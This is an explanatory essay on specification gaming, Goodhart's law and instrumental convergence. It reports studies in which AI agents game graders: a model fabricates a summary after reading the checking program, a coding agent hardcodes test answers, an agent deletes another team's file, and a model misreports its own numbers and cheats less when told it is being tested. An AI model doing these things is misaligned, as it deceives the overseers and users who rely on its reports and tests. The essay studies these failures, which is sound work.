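# Specification gaming, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence, and whether homeostatic goals answer them

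## What the three terms refer to

Specification gaming, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence are three ideas about how a system that pursues a goal can end up doing something its designers never wanted. Specification gaming is behaviour that meets an objective as literally stated but misses its purpose. Goodhart's law, from economics, is the claim that a measure stops tracking what it stood for once people make it a target. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as survival and resources. People who write about AI safety often mention the three together, so a newcomer could take them for three names for the same thing.

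### Agents, scores and goals

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training agents by trial and error, the designers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. According to Murphy's book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent's task is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. Some researchers hold that every goal or purpose can be described this way. Murphy calls this claim the reward hypothesis and adds that whether it is true depends on what one means by "goals and purposes".

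In an invented example, an agent has the job of keeping an office bin stocked with 100 paperclips. The agent can order from suppliers and move a small robot arm. It can observe the bin only through a sensor, a camera with a counting program, which reports a count once an hour. The designers give the agent a reward of 1 for each hour in which the sensor reports 100, and 0 for every other hour.

An action's expected reward is the sum of its possible total rewards, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose the bin is empty at the start of a ten-hour day. Courier A arrives at once nine times in ten and otherwise doesn't come. Courier B always arrives after two hours. If nobody takes any paperclips that day, ordering from A has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and ordering from B has an expected reward of 8. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward,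 so it orders from A.

The designers want the bin to hold 100 usable paperclips whenever somebody reaches in. That is the true objective, whether or not anyone has written it down. The sensor's count is a proxy, the measurable stand-in that the agent works with. Designers have little choice but to use proxies. In the set-up described in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), the designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to codify, so the agent optimises a proxy reward that only approximates them. A reward learned from people's choices between outcomes is still a proxy.

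A proxy can be wrong without doing harm. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term "misspecification" only when the proxy ranks outcomes differently from the true objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest example of a harmless error, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. If a sensor always reads three too high, an agent told to get the count as high as possible will act as it would with an accurate sensor, but an agent told to reach exactly 100 will leave the bin three short. Misspecification therefore means any difference between the proxy and the true objective that changes which behaviour scores best, and whether a particular error qualifies depends partly on what the agent is told to do with the number.

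How much a misspecification matters depends on optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for behaviour that scores well on the proxy. Training is the obvious source, since each round adjusts the agent's internal parameters towards whatever scored well in the last. Wahi describes two other sources that leave the parameters unchanged. A system can generate many candidate outputs and keep the highest-scoring one, as if the agent at the bin drafted fifty delivery plans and used the one with the best forecast reading. Or somebody can keep revising the system's standing instructions and retain the revisions that raise the score. In one production system, one such revision raised the share of rationales that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was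 its actual job, did not change.

A reward is something designers give an agent, and a goal is something the agent pursues. Training an agent on a reward does not guarantee that it will have the corresponding goal. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that machine-learning researchers commonly assume a trained model satisfies its training objective, and that under realistic conditions it never quite does. To keep the bin example simple, suppose that its agent does pursue readings of 100 for their own sake. Those readings are then its final goal. Anything it pursues because it helps with the readings, such as credit with a supplier, is an instrumental goal.

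### Three things that can happen at the bin

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The robot arm does this if it props a photograph of 100 paperclips in front of the camera. From then on, the sensor reports 100 every hour and the agent collects its full reward while the bin runs empty. People also game specifications, for example when a student copies a classmate's homework to get the marks.

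Specification gaming is a kind of behaviour that can be observed directly, and one clear case is enough to establish that it happened. It is usually called reward hacking when the objective is a reward signal used in training, though writers differ on what counts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* cites a formal definition that requires performance under the true reward to fall. Wahi also counts exploits that raise the proxy and leave the quality of the work unchanged, as the prompt with the judge's vocabulary did. The photograph example meets both definitions, at least once the staff have emptied the bin.

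In another version of the example, there is no photograph. Over the years the office has bought paperclips from a dozen suppliers, and with all of them a reading of 100 has meant about 95 usable paperclips. The agent tries many more suppliers and chooses the one whose deliveries keep the reading at 100 for longest. That supplier's paperclips are so soft that they bend on first use, and people drop them back in the bin. The sensor counts bent paperclips too, so the reading hardly changes from week to week, but a reading of 100 now means perhaps five usable paperclips.

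Although nobody has covered the camera, the count no longer carries the information it used to, because the agent chose suppliers by the count. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this a Goodhart effect, in which optimisation collapses the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point more generally in 1975. Writing about British monetary policy, he said that a statistical pattern found in past data will usually break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". Others have since applied the term "Goodhart's law" to so many cases that Manheim and Garrabrant think its meaning may have become ambiguous, and they separate four mechanisms that can break the relationship.

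Goodhart's law is therefore a statistical claim about how two quantities vary together. Confirming it requires readings and counts of usable stock from before and after the agent began selecting on the readings; a film of the robot arm would not help. The law does not require a motive, so the agent that settled on soft paperclips need not have had any notion of softness. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports a shared finding that the gap between proxy and true quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends.

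Instrumental convergence can arise even when all the earlier faults are fixed. In this version, the sensor is accurate and ignores bent paperclips, the supplier is decent, and the bin is full. The agent works out that a power cut would stop it from reordering, so it buys a backup battery. It also works out that the cleaners sometimes move the bin, so it stations the robot arm beside the bin at night. Its instructions mention neither batteries nor cleaners, and it doesn't value a battery for its own sake. It buys one because it can restock the bin only while it is running.

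Instrumental convergence means that agents with different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. For example, a battery that helps an agent make paperclips would also help it regulate a greenhouse's temperature or calculate the digits of pi. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that several instrumental goals would, if achieved, raise an agent's chance of realising its final goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) calls an instrumental goal convergent when it serves many different final goals.

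A goal is instrumental when an agent pursues it as a means to something else. Steven Byrnes, in *The technical alignment problem* (revised January 2026), contrasts a person who wants to live as long as possible because life is wonderful with one who is old, sick and exhausted but refuses to die before finishing a novel. Both try to stay alive, but only the novelist's goal of survival is instrumental. If designers built a love of survival into an agent, it would also guard its power supply, but that would not be evidence for instrumental convergence.

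The thesis is about means, and it joins two claims with the words "implying that". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates them. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Goal Realization could be true even if no agent had ever bought a battery. Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit, which is a prediction about behaviour, is much harder to establish, because agents have several goals and do not always sacrifice the rest to one. An agent that also cared about the office's budget might recognise that a battery would be useful and still not buy it.

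### One problem or several, and one proposed remedy

In Bostrom's famous thought experiment, an agent told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Murphy uses it as an example of reward hacking, since the user forgot to add constraints such as not killing people. It also illustrates instrumental convergence, because the agent kills people to free up resources, and the pursuit of resources is a standard example of that term. The harm seems to fit Goodhart's law too, since it comes from increasing the number of paperclips far beyond the range in which more of them were a good thing.

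Writers disagree about whether the three terms describe one problem or several related ones. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) traces all specification gaming to Goodhart's law. Byrnes treats Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence as separate problems that are worse in combination, and equates specification gaming with a reward function that does not match the designer's intentions. Maier and colleagues link misspecification, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence in a single chain of argument, and say that the literature rarely connects them.

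The disagreement matters in practice. If a single fault caused everything that went wrong at the bin, one change to the design should fix it all. But if there were several faults, a designer could stop the photographs and still find the robot arm standing guard.

In January 2025, Roland Pihlakas and Three Laws (a forum name) published the post *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. It introduces the paperclip maximiser as the classic product of unbounded maximisation and calls specification gaming, Goodhart's law and "even" instrumental convergence closely related phenomena. It proposes homeostatic goals as a safer design, modelled on living things, which do badly with too much food or warmth as well as with too little. A homeostatic agent tries to keep each of several quantities near a target value, called a set point, and treats both excess and shortage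 as worse.

One of the post's examples is the task of making 100 paperclips. An agent with homeostatic goals would treat 101 paperclips as a small error, and it would also have other quantities to regulate, perhaps its monthly spending and the noise it makes. The question is which of the three failures this design removes and which it only moves elsewhere.

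## Specification gaming

Krakovna and colleagues had already collected around 60 examples of specification gaming when they published their definition of it in 2020. Three cases have become standard, and in each, one can identify exactly where the literal specification differed from the intended outcome.

### The boat, the block and the tomatoes

In 2016 Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described an agent that played Coast Runners, a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they used a proxy, a reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The boat learned to go round in circles, hitting the same blocks again and again, because it was rewarded for each hit whether or not it had got any further along the course.

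The green blocks were a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. Under a potential-based reward, every position has a number, and the agent receives the number of its new position minus that of its old one. A boat gains reward as it moves forward but loses the same amount by the time it returns to where it started, so a full circle adds nothing if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

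Another agent was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face when the agent wasn't touching the block. The agent flipped the red block over, which put the bottom face on top. The height of that face is a reasonable proxy for stacking only while the block is upright, and the reward didn't check that it was. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller specification would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions.

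The tomato-watering task comes from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017 in which an agent moves about a grid. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) describes a task in which the agent should water tomato plants but can also use a bucket to alter its own observations so that every tomato looks watered. The true objective is watered plants, and the proxy is plants that look watered to the agent. The designers left a gap by basing the reward on these observations, which the agent can change while the tomatoes stay dry.

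The 2020 definition fits all three cases without assuming anything about the agents' intentions, but its weak point is that it depends on what the designers intended. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that astonished human experts and helped it win the game. The flipped block was also a surprising route to a high score. Krakovna and colleagues put both on one spectrum of unexpected solutions and admit that they have no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. Telling them apart requires knowing what the designers wanted, which is easy for a boat race but much harder when a user asks an assistant to "tidy up" a shared folder.

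Specification gaming can also occur when people judge the results instead of writing the reward by hand. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent learning to grasp an object from human feedback. It hovered between the camera and the object, so the evaluators thought it was holding the object.

### Tampering, misgeneralisation and incompetence

Reward tampering means raising the score by changing the process that measures or computes it. The bucket and the photograph in front of the paperclip camera are both examples. The boat did not tamper, since the game counted its hits correctly. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and think the line between it and other hacking is somewhat imprecise. If the agent's record of its situation includes the bucket, a designer could penalise its use in the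 reward, and forgetting to do so would be an ordinary omission.

Krakovna and colleagues give a practical reason for keeping the separate term. Designers tend to assume that an agent can't affect its own specification. This assumption holds inside a sealed simulation but fails in the world, where the reward function is stored on a computer and preferences are in people's heads. In their hypothetical example, a traffic management system could score well either by giving users good directions or by nudging them towards destinations that are easier to reach.

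In goal misgeneralisation, the objective is correct, but the agent learns a different goal that coincided with it during training. Suppose the office replaces its camera with a sensor that counts only usable paperclips and can't be fooled. During training, paperclips always arrive in blue boxes. The agent might learn to fill the bin from blue boxes, since doing so always earns full reward. If the supplier then changes its packaging so that staples come in the blue boxes, the agent would fill the bin with staples.

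The reward function correctly gives the staples zero, so rewriting it would not have helped, though more varied boxes during training might have. The agent competently pursues the wrong thing and scores badly, which distinguishes this failure from specification gaming, where an agent scores well while failing at the intended task.

An incompetent agent also scores badly, but it isn't doing anything else well. In one gridworld, where the reward matches the true objective, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had to get past lava whose position had changed. Çağatan and Zhao report a run in which the model misjudged where the safe gap was and moved up into the lava, which served no objective, stated or learned.

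In the same experiments, small language models trained to cross an island learned to walk into the water. Each step lost a point and the water ended the episode, so drowning at once lost fewer points than wandering. This case is harder to classify, because the behaviour resembles a loophole but still scored poorly. In one run with the same reward, a larger model found the real goal and scored close to the maximum. The small models had failed to learn the task, possibly because they mistook the water for the goal.

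### Which proxies can be hacked

Skalse and colleagues gave reward hacking its first formal definition. Take two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, and write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under each. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If R₁ is the proxy and R₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy score and lowers the true one. If the set of policies contains no such pair, the two reward functions are unhackable. A switch that changes one score and leaves the other the same does not make them hackable.

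Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares equally about all three rooms, so the true reward is 1 for each. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot picks a fixed set of rooms. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks two sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

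Chance changes this. The first three policies below are fixed choices from that house, and the last is a gamble between two of them.

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward (attic and bedroom) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the kitchen | 1 | 0 |
| Clean the attic and the bedroom | 2 | 2 |
| Clean the attic and the bedroom with probability ¼, otherwise nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The proxy does not reverse the true reward's ranking of any two of the three fixed policies. It scores "nothing" and "kitchen" equally, which the definition permits. But if the robot may also gamble, the proxy and the true reward form a hackable pair, because the gamble scores higher than "kitchen" on the proxy (0.5 to 0) and lower on the true reward (0.5 to 1).

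The same construction shows that almost any proxy is hackable. A coin can select the best policy with probability p and the worst policy otherwise. As p rises from 0 to 1, both scores rise in a straight line. For any other policy, one value of p matches its true score and one value matches its proxy score. For the kitchen policy, these are ½ and 0. Whenever the two values differ, a coin set between them (here ¼) beats the policy on one measure and loses to it on the other. A pair is therefore unhackable only if the two values are equal for every policy, which means that both reward functions rank all policies in the same order. The only exception is a proxy that gives every policy the same score. It never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, but an agent can't learn anything from it.

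The coin argument covers agents that can make one random choice at the start and stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for agents that randomise again at each step, and show that it still holds when only near-optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are considered. But when the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

Calling a pair of rewards hackable means only that optimising the proxy could make things worse, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict. It includes harmless reversals, in which some excellent behaviour scores badly on the proxy. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Still, the theorem shows that a proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward cannot come with a general guarantee of safety. Safety has to come from restricting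 the policies or limiting the search. The theorem assumes nothing about the shape of the reward, so it applies to a reward that peaks at a set point as well as to one that rises forever.

### How often language models do it

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, test language models in eight settings, each with an unintended action that scores well. In one, it is the last day of the quarter and the model can reach its sales quota only by logging an invalid sale, such as a colleague's. In another, the model must complete several tasks from text files, one of which is empty, and the program that grades the answers checks only their format. In a third, the model is a customer-service agent that should send every customer a link for rating it, and the researchers compare how often it leaves out the link for a rude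 customer and for a friendly one.

Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. The sales setting, which used a quota, had one of the highest average rates of gaming. A quota is a fixed target, so specification gaming evidently doesn't require an objective that rewards increasing something without limit.

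The study also compared four pairs of open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% of its earlier level. Averaged across models, it rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Some of this rise may not reflect a greater inclination to game, because some models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat at them before the training.

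*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents for specification gaming on 30 long programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests that checked features one at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined those features in ways the specification already required. They call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

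Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but fewer of the hidden ones, and this gap grew with the size of the task. Among the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In the most blatant case, OpenAI's Codex agent produced a "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table matching the visible test programs to stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

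Such deliberate exploits were rare, but agents more often built features that worked separately and broke when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Attributing the whole gap between visible and hidden test results to reward hacking would overstate the case, because an agent that sincerely tried to build a working database but lacked the ability would also show a gap.

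A further experiment helps to separate the two explanations. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests for combined features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could do the work once the score depended on it. But the gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly moved on several other tasks, which looks more like incompetence. The same group had earlier studied agents' code for graphics processors. In 73.8% of cases, the agents made a piece of code faster in isolation without improving its effect on a full training workload.

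Çağatan and Zhao rewrote the old gridworlds as text in June 2026 so that language models could play them. Each run has an observed reward, the proxy, and a hidden reward that tracks what the designers wanted. In the tomato environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 13.26 on the observed reward and 3.41 on the hidden one. In the boat race, the same model got stuck stepping on and off a single rewarded tile, even after writing in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth.

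The boat result is weaker evidence than it looks. A Qwen model that completed proper laps earned more observed reward than GPT-5-mini did (24.07 against 9.43), so looping was a poor way to collect even the proxy reward. Training produced a clearer case. The researchers trained smaller Qwen models, which initially scored near the minimum on both observed and hidden reward, to maximize the observed reward. After training, these models earned an observed reward of about 22, nearly as much as the model that completed laps, but their hidden reward was near zero.

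A model can also score well on a safety test by accident. One gridworld contains a tile that may shut the agent down, and a safe agent should not avoid it. The Qwen model that had completed the laps got a hidden reward of 41.27 there, about the maximum possible. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the tile for an object to collect, walked into it, and after the shutdown concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

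Newer models have since replaced most of those used in these studies. Among the newest, measured rates of specification gaming vary widely with the model and the test. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes 25 reward-hacking scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that was asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

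*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on a different benchmark, still in development, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. The Fable runs looked so honest that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders were wrong, but a closer look showed that Fable had misreported the numbers its own code used.

Peralice then took an environment in which Fable 5.2 cheated 34% of the time and added one sentence saying it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it fits with figures from Anthropic. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of being tested appeared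 to shape a real choice in 43% of the company's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. Low cheating rates on tests may therefore understate how often the newest models cheat when they don't suspect a test.

### Whether understanding the request is enough

Unlike the boat, a language model has a concept of a race and could explain why nobody wants a boat that circles for points. One might therefore expect specification gaming to fade as models get better at inferring what people mean.

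Some evidence suggests that quite a lot of gaming comes from unclear instructions or the lack of an honest alternative. Çağatan and Zhao's prompts didn't mention the goal of the boat race. When they told one of the weaker Qwen models to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96. In SpecBench, stronger models had smaller gaps. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers in the data-entry setting fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%.

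But a model can understand a request and still not carry it out. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 saw that the article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, found that only the format mattered, and made up a summary. It is unlikely to have thought that the user wanted a summary of a missing article. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a hacking rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, and 20.0% with a prompt against hacking. Peralice's extra sentence helped even though it gave Fable 5.2 no new information about the task, so the model's cheating probably didn't come from misunderstanding the task.

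Training probably explains this, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including behaviour that the model could recognise as unwanted. Krakovna and colleagues warned in 2020 that a better algorithm might exploit a slight misspecification that a weaker one would never find. Greater capability can make a model better both at understanding what people want and at finding loopholes, but the two abilities need not improve at the same rate. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgement, and it seems at odds with the 0.8% on Gray Swan's tracker. Both could be true if Astra rarely takes the kinds of shortcut that the tracker looks for but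 still tailors its ordinary work to the grader.

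## Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law grew out of the failure of an equation for Britain's demand for money, the amount people and firms wanted to hold. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls joining the Bank of England in 1968 and having to find out whether incomes and interest rates predicted this demand. In 1970 they seemed to. The Bank used this as one argument for abolishing its direct limits on lending, since it could manage a predictable demand for money through interest rates alone. The limits ended in 1971, and over the next two years the broad measure of money, which includes interest-bearing deposits, grew far faster than the equation predicted.

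Goodhart attributes much of this to the policy change itself. Once banks were free to compete for deposits, they offered such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back in a bank. Such loans increase the money total without anyone buying anything.

Central banks in other countries had similar trouble. Each had picked a measure of money to guide its policy, usually the one with the steadiest past relationship to national income, and by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart noticed that the chosen measure almost always failed worst. Luck could explain part of this, since some of the measure's past steadiness was probably chance and should not be expected to last. But that would only bring it down to the level of the other measures, not below it.

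At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart turned the observation into his sentence about statistical regularities collapsing under pressure, which he meant as a joking footnote. In his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls it a throwaway line based on only limited observation. He contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a worked-out economic argument that people change their behaviour when the rules that govern them change. Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of that argument but is more general, because the authorities also have a reason to cheat. They want to show that they have met the targets they set, so they may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

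The version most people quote came later, in 1997, when the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a paper on the audit of British universities, that "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". One of her examples was the upper second, the second-highest class of British degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less it helps to distinguish between them.

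The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. As quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant, he held that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The claim about damage to the social processes goes further than Goodhart did. For example, a school that drops music to drill its pupils for a test harms their education as well as making the test a less accurate measure of it.

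In 1975, Goodhart was writing about a relationship between two quantities in an economy, and the banks that disrupted it were not rewarded for hitting a money target. Strathern wrote about measures of people's performance. AI researchers mostly use her version, with a training objective in place of the examination. They often add that pursuing the proxy hard enough will worsen results on the true objective. That claim is much stronger than Goodhart's or Strathern's, and it isn't always true.

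### Regressional Goodhart

Whether Goodhart's law holds depends largely on which of Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants applies. In the regressional variant, an option's proxy score U is its true value V plus noise X, or U = V + X. Choosing the option with the highest U selects partly for high V and partly for high X, so the chosen option's true value will usually be lower than its score.

The standard human example, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the taxonomy, *New paper* (2018), is basketball. Height helps, but the best player at the time was only six foot three, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably be worse. An AI example is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Part of the winning answer's score is likely to come from the scoring program's error. Even so, OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports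 that sampling 64 answers worked better than reinforcement learning for WebGPT, an early model that browsed the web to answer questions.

Suppose that V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. U then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Now take an option that scores 4. V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so on average each must supply half of the 4. In general,

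E[V | U = u] = u/2,

which means that an option's expected true value is half its proxy score.

The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution averages about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring of a million options therefore scores about 4.86 × √2 ≈ 6.9 and has a true value of about 3.4. Scoring it again with fresh noise would give about 3.4 on average.

| Number of options | Proxy score of the winner | Expected true value of the winner | True value of the best option available |
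|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The winner's true value is likely to be well below its score of 6.9, and the gap between score and true value grows as the search gets longer. But a longer search never lowers the winner's true value. The winner out of a million is better than the winner out of a thousand, and much better than an option picked at random, which is worth 0 on average. Correcting for the noise wouldn't change the choice, because halving every score leaves the same option on top.

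Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four variants, since it affects every inexact measure. It is also the mildest, and *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* denies that it is Goodhart's law at all. Drake, who co-wrote *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, recalls once thinking the law meant that optimising any imperfect proxy hard enough must fail, and then hearing objections based on normal distributions like these. The assumption of normality matters because, if the noise produces extreme values much more often than the true value does, a long search can end up selecting almost nothing but noise.

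### Extremal and causal Goodhart

In the extremal variant, optimisation reaches scores far outside the range in which anyone checked the proxy, and the old relationship no longer holds there. One of the two ways Manheim and Garrabrant say this can happen is a change of regime, where V equals U + x up to some threshold and U + y beyond it. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate up to its design limit but read too low in stronger winds, so a reading near the limit can accompany far more damage than past readings would suggest.

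The designers may instead have used a simplified model whose error was too small to notice. Suppose that V = U − U²/10, and that the designers had only seen options with U between 0 and 1. In that range the squared term subtracts at most 0.1, so U looks like an excellent proxy. But V peaks at 2.5, when U is 5. V falls back to 0 when U is 10, and to −20 when U is 20, which is far worse than if the designers had not optimised at all.

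The human taste for sugar is an everyday example. Sweetness was a decent guide to nutrition when sweet food was scarce, but people can now get far more of it, and eating too much makes them ill. A program that grades an AI system's answers can fail in the same way. If the answers in its training data were all a few paragraphs long, and the longer ones were usually more helpful, it may give its highest score to a forty-page answer.

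The causal variant requires an intervention, whereas regressional and extremal effects can arise when someone merely selects among existing options. In the simplest model, V causes U, and someone then sets U directly, which leaves V unchanged. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes pupils' marks. High marks were evidence of learning because learning produced them, but the new marks were produced by the teacher's change.

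Interventions can also fail when the proxy and the true objective share a cause. Training pupils in general test-taking skills will raise their marks on two different tests, but afterwards a high mark on one is a poorer guide to the mark on the other. Sometimes the intervention changes the conditions that a model described. For example, a company may use a map of wind speeds to site its windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind.

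Alzheimer's research may be a more serious case. Mateusz points out in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* that researchers long suspected amyloid plaques in the brain of helping to cause the disease, and developed drugs against them. If the plaques are only a symptom, clearing them may not help the patient. *What is Causal Goodhart?* gives the usual AI example, wireheading, which is a form of reward tampering like the photograph in front of the paperclip camera.

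An intervention of this kind may fail to help, and it can also do harm, either directly or by hiding useful information. A patient on a useless drug still gets the side effects, and a school with altered marks can no longer use them to tell which pupils need extra teaching.

### Adversarial Goodhart

The adversarial variant involves another agent with its own goals. The best-known example is the cobra effect, named after a story from colonial India that may not be true. In the story, the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill for the money, and there were more cobras in the end than before.

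An adversary can also exploit a proxy when nobody is offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant give a small model of this, which they link to Campbell's law. Suppose a manager picks projects by their forecast profit, U = V + X, where V is the actual profit and X is the forecaster's error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. A contractor decides which proposals reach the manager and wants the manager to pick projects that use the contractor's machines. W is a project's use of those machines minus the average use.

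The contractor passes the manager only the proposals for which W × X is large. In some of these, the forecast is too optimistic and the project uses many machines. In the rest, the forecast is too pessimistic and the project uses few. The contractor gains nothing on average across these proposals, so the filter is hard to spot. But the manager then picks the proposals with the highest forecasts, which tend to be the optimistic ones, and ends up with many of the contractor's machines even though the contractor never altered a forecast.

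Goodhart himself has worked on an AI example. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, consider a statistician who trains a scoring formula on honest data and then makes it public. The formula could be one that a lender uses to score applications for credit. Future applicants can inflate the figures they submit, at a cost. If the formula awards β points for each unit of some figure, and inflating the figure by a units costs ca²/2, the applicant's net gain is

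βa − ca²/2,

which is largest when a = β/c. The applicant's score then rises by β²/c. With β = 2 and c = 4, everyone inflates the figure by half a unit, gains one point and pays a cost of 0.5.

The lender can correct its predictions by subtracting one point from every score. But an applicant who stopped inflating would then score a point too low, so everyone keeps inflating, at a cost of 0.5 each and with no benefit. The inflation grows with the square of β, so statistical methods that keep a formula's weights small will reduce it. The correction works only if the lender knows the cost of inflating and that cost is the same for everyone. If some applicants could inflate their figures at a lower cost than others, no single deduction would fix the scores.

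The British events of the early 1970s don't fit neatly into any one of the four variants. The Bank of England changed the rules, which looks like the causal variant, but the relationship broke down because banks and borrowers reacted for their own profit. Manheim and Garrabrant say that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

Mateusz classifies the failures differently, by whether the optimiser is wrong about which things cause which, the shape of the relationship between them, or the distribution of the noise. On this view, an optimiser with all the relevant facts and enough computing power to use them would have no Goodhart problem. Mateusz also finds that mistakes about noise are fairly harmless when the noise is added to the true value, because they do not change which action is best. This agrees with the example of the million options above, where people who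 relied on the proxy misjudged how good the winner was but still got a good one.

### The reverse Goodhart puzzle

In the extremal example, the designers missed the term −U²/10. If it had been +U²/10, their error would have looked just as small, but optimisation would have given them far more than they hoped for. In *The reverse Goodhart problem*, Stuart Armstrong asks why anyone should expect the missing term to be negative rather than positive.

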